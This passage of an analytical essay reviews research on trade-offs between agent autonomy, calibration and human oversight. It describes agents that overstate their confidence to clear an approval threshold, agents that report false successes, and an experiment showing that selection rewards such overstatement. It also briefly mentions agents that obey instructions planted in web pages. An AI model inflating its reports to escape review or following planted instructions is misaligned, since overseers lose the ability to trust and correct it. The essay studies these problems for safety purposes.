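Suppose the operator wants to approve every action with at least an 80% chance of success, each action is worth 0.8, and k is 80. The formula gives a threshold of 90%. The penalty for reporting 90% instead of 80% is 80 × 0.01, or 0.8, which equals the value of approval. Agents with a lower chance of success would lose more than they gained by reporting 90%, so they report honestly and the rule blocks their actions. The operator makes every decision correctly, even though many of the reports are false. So good oversight does not always require perfect calibration.

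This solution assumes that all the actions are worth the same and that the agent adjusts only its report, not its choice of action. It also needs a large enough k. If k were 10, the formula would give a threshold of 108%, and no threshold up to 100% could separate the good actions from the bad ones.

### How far short of the corner?

The theorem rules out only having all three properties at their exact maximum together. If 2% of tasks fall below the threshold, an agent can be perfectly helpful and calibrated and still act alone on the other 98%. As agents become more reliable, they can get closer to the maximum of all three.

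To test the predicted incentives, the researchers gave 100 questions on arithmetic, facts and coding to Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model. They sampled up to 32 answers per question and kept the one with the highest score, which combined calibration with a bonus for clearing the confidence threshold. They measured confidence from the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, because its stated confidence varied too little to be useful. In an earlier version, the model stated 100% confidence in 93% of the selected answers and 95% in the rest.

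Without the bonus, choosing from 32 answers halved the calibration error compared with taking a single answer. The largest bonus raised the error by 41% compared with no bonus. With a threshold of 70%, about 66% of the selected answers to hard questions had confidence between 70% and 80%, compared with 19% without selection. Overstatement stopped growing once the bonus was large, because an agent gains nothing by going further past the threshold. Two other small models gave similar results.

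These experiments confirm that the scoring formula favours overstatement. But the researchers built the bonus into the selection rule and did not train any models, so the results don't show how often deployed agents learn to overstate.

### Is asking for approval a loss?

An operator who requires approval below 90% confidence wants the agent to ask when its best action has an 80% chance of success. If the agent had full autonomy, the rule would never stop it. The first row of the table therefore describes an agent that works as this operator intends, and according to the paper, the EU AI Act's article on human oversight requires the behavior in that row.

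Asking has drawbacks, however. If agents take 10,000 actions a day, 5% of them need approval and each review takes five minutes, the operator needs about five full-time reviewers. Reviewers may also approve requests without reading them. In some settings, nobody can answer in time. A self-driving car that has low confidence in a lane change can't wait for a reviewer, so it should take the cautious action and stay in its lane.

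Both of the paper's proposed solutions reduce the agent's autonomy. In one, the agent hands tasks below the threshold to a competent person or a stronger model, which preserves helpfulness if the delegate does the work well. In the other, a separate critic reports the confidence and earns rewards only for accuracy. This removes the incentive to overstate, but the critic has to estimate the true chance of success about as accurately as the agent does.

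That condition is hard to meet because current agents often predict their own success poorly. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found that some agents that succeeded on 22% of tasks predicted a success rate of 77%. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found overconfidence in every model they tested, and it worsened in several leading models as a task went on. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their inflated estimates.

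The trilemma doesn't explain such errors, since it assumes that the agent knows its true chance. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* attributes the overconfidence of most current models to training that rewards confident-sounding answers and doesn't score calibration. Better methods can reduce these errors. Kaddour and colleagues got the best-calibrated estimates by telling the agent to look for bugs, and Barkan and colleagues found that some models became less overconfident after experiencing failures. Until estimates improve, a 90% rule will let through many actions that should have needed approval, even if the agent has nothing to gain by overstating its confidence.

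### The Coherence Trilemma

Some claims about agents have the same "pick two" form but no proof. Fukui (2026), in *Alignment as Iatrogenesis*, another version of *Alignment Backfire*, proposes that an aligned system can't have all three of these properties:

- Internal coherence: its private reasoning is consistent and matches what it says in public.
- External conformity: it follows its safety instructions.
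- Transparency: its behaviour reflects its real assessment of the situation, including any specific harm.

Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, says this is "not a mathematical impossibility theorem". In the simulations behind the proposal, ten AI agents played residents of a facility where an authority figure presided over increasing sexual coercion and punishment. Some had instructions to refuse harmful demands and protect vulnerable people.

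These instructions don't force a conflict. An agent could privately judge a demand abusive, say so publicly and refuse to take part, which would satisfy all three properties. If the instructions required the agent to hide its assessment, conformity and transparency would conflict even without the third property.

Much of the evidence rests on a "dissociation index", which Fukui calculates by counting keywords and marks of private speech. The index rises with private thoughts and protective language and falls with sexual content. It doesn't measure whether an agent's private thoughts contradict its public statements. A group that thinks carefully, defends the victims and avoids sexual content would get a high score, although this could be good behaviour.

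The index rose with the share of instructed agents in 15 of 16 languages, but all of those simulations used one model, Llama 3.3 70B. With GPT-4o mini, the index didn't work because the model expressed almost no private thoughts. The safety instructions also stayed in English when the agents spoke another language, which may have affected the results. *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* interprets the results as showing that Llama gives up coherence, GPT-4o mini gives up transparency and Qwen3 gives up conformity. Even if this is right, finding a different weakness in each of three models doesn't show that every model must have one.

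Later work gives further reasons for doubt. Fukui's *How Do Language Models Process Ethical Instructions?* (2026) tested how different kinds of ethical instruction affected the index in more than 600 simulations with four models. The pattern previously found with Llama in Japanese did not appear in the other three models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 combined extensive deliberation, consistent values and attention to other agents as individuals. Those aren't the three properties of the trilemma, so this is not a direct counterexample. Fukui planned a separate 450-run experiment to test the trilemma itself. *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026) found that removing sexual content from the index increased one measured effect by about a third, and suggested that the index may need revising.

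### Generality, agency and alignment

On the forum LessWrong, a user called black flag conjectures more broadly that an AI can fully excel at only two of generality, agency and alignment. Generality means competence across many subjects, and agency means choosing and pursuing goals independently. The argument rests on examples such as chatbots, which are general and fairly well aligned but take few actions on their own, and the Go-playing program AlphaGo, which pursues a goal but can only play Go. According to black flag, a system that was both general and highly agentic would be hard to align.

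The chatbot example is now out of date. By 2026, models such as Claude Fable 5.1 could both answer questions on many subjects and carry out long tasks with software tools. These agents are not perfectly aligned, and earlier sections described agents that reported false successes or obeyed instructions planted in web pages. But the word "fully" makes the conjecture hard to test, because any fault in an agent would seem to confirm it.

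A more useful version of the claim would be that giving a general model more independence makes it less safe. Kolluri and colleagues' redesigned agent is evidence against this as a general rule, because it needed less human approval than an ordinary agent and resisted planted instructions better. This concerns security against outsiders, which is only part of alignment, but it shows that a better design can increase independence and safety together.

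AlphaGo's narrowness also has two separate advantages. Success is exactly defined, and the system can only place stones on a board. A developer can limit a general agent's actions too, for example by letting it read a company's accounts but not make payments. That reduces the agent's independence in one area without making it less knowledgeable. black flag accepts that future alignment methods might overcome the trilemma, so the post describes a difficulty for developers rather than a limit on every possible system.
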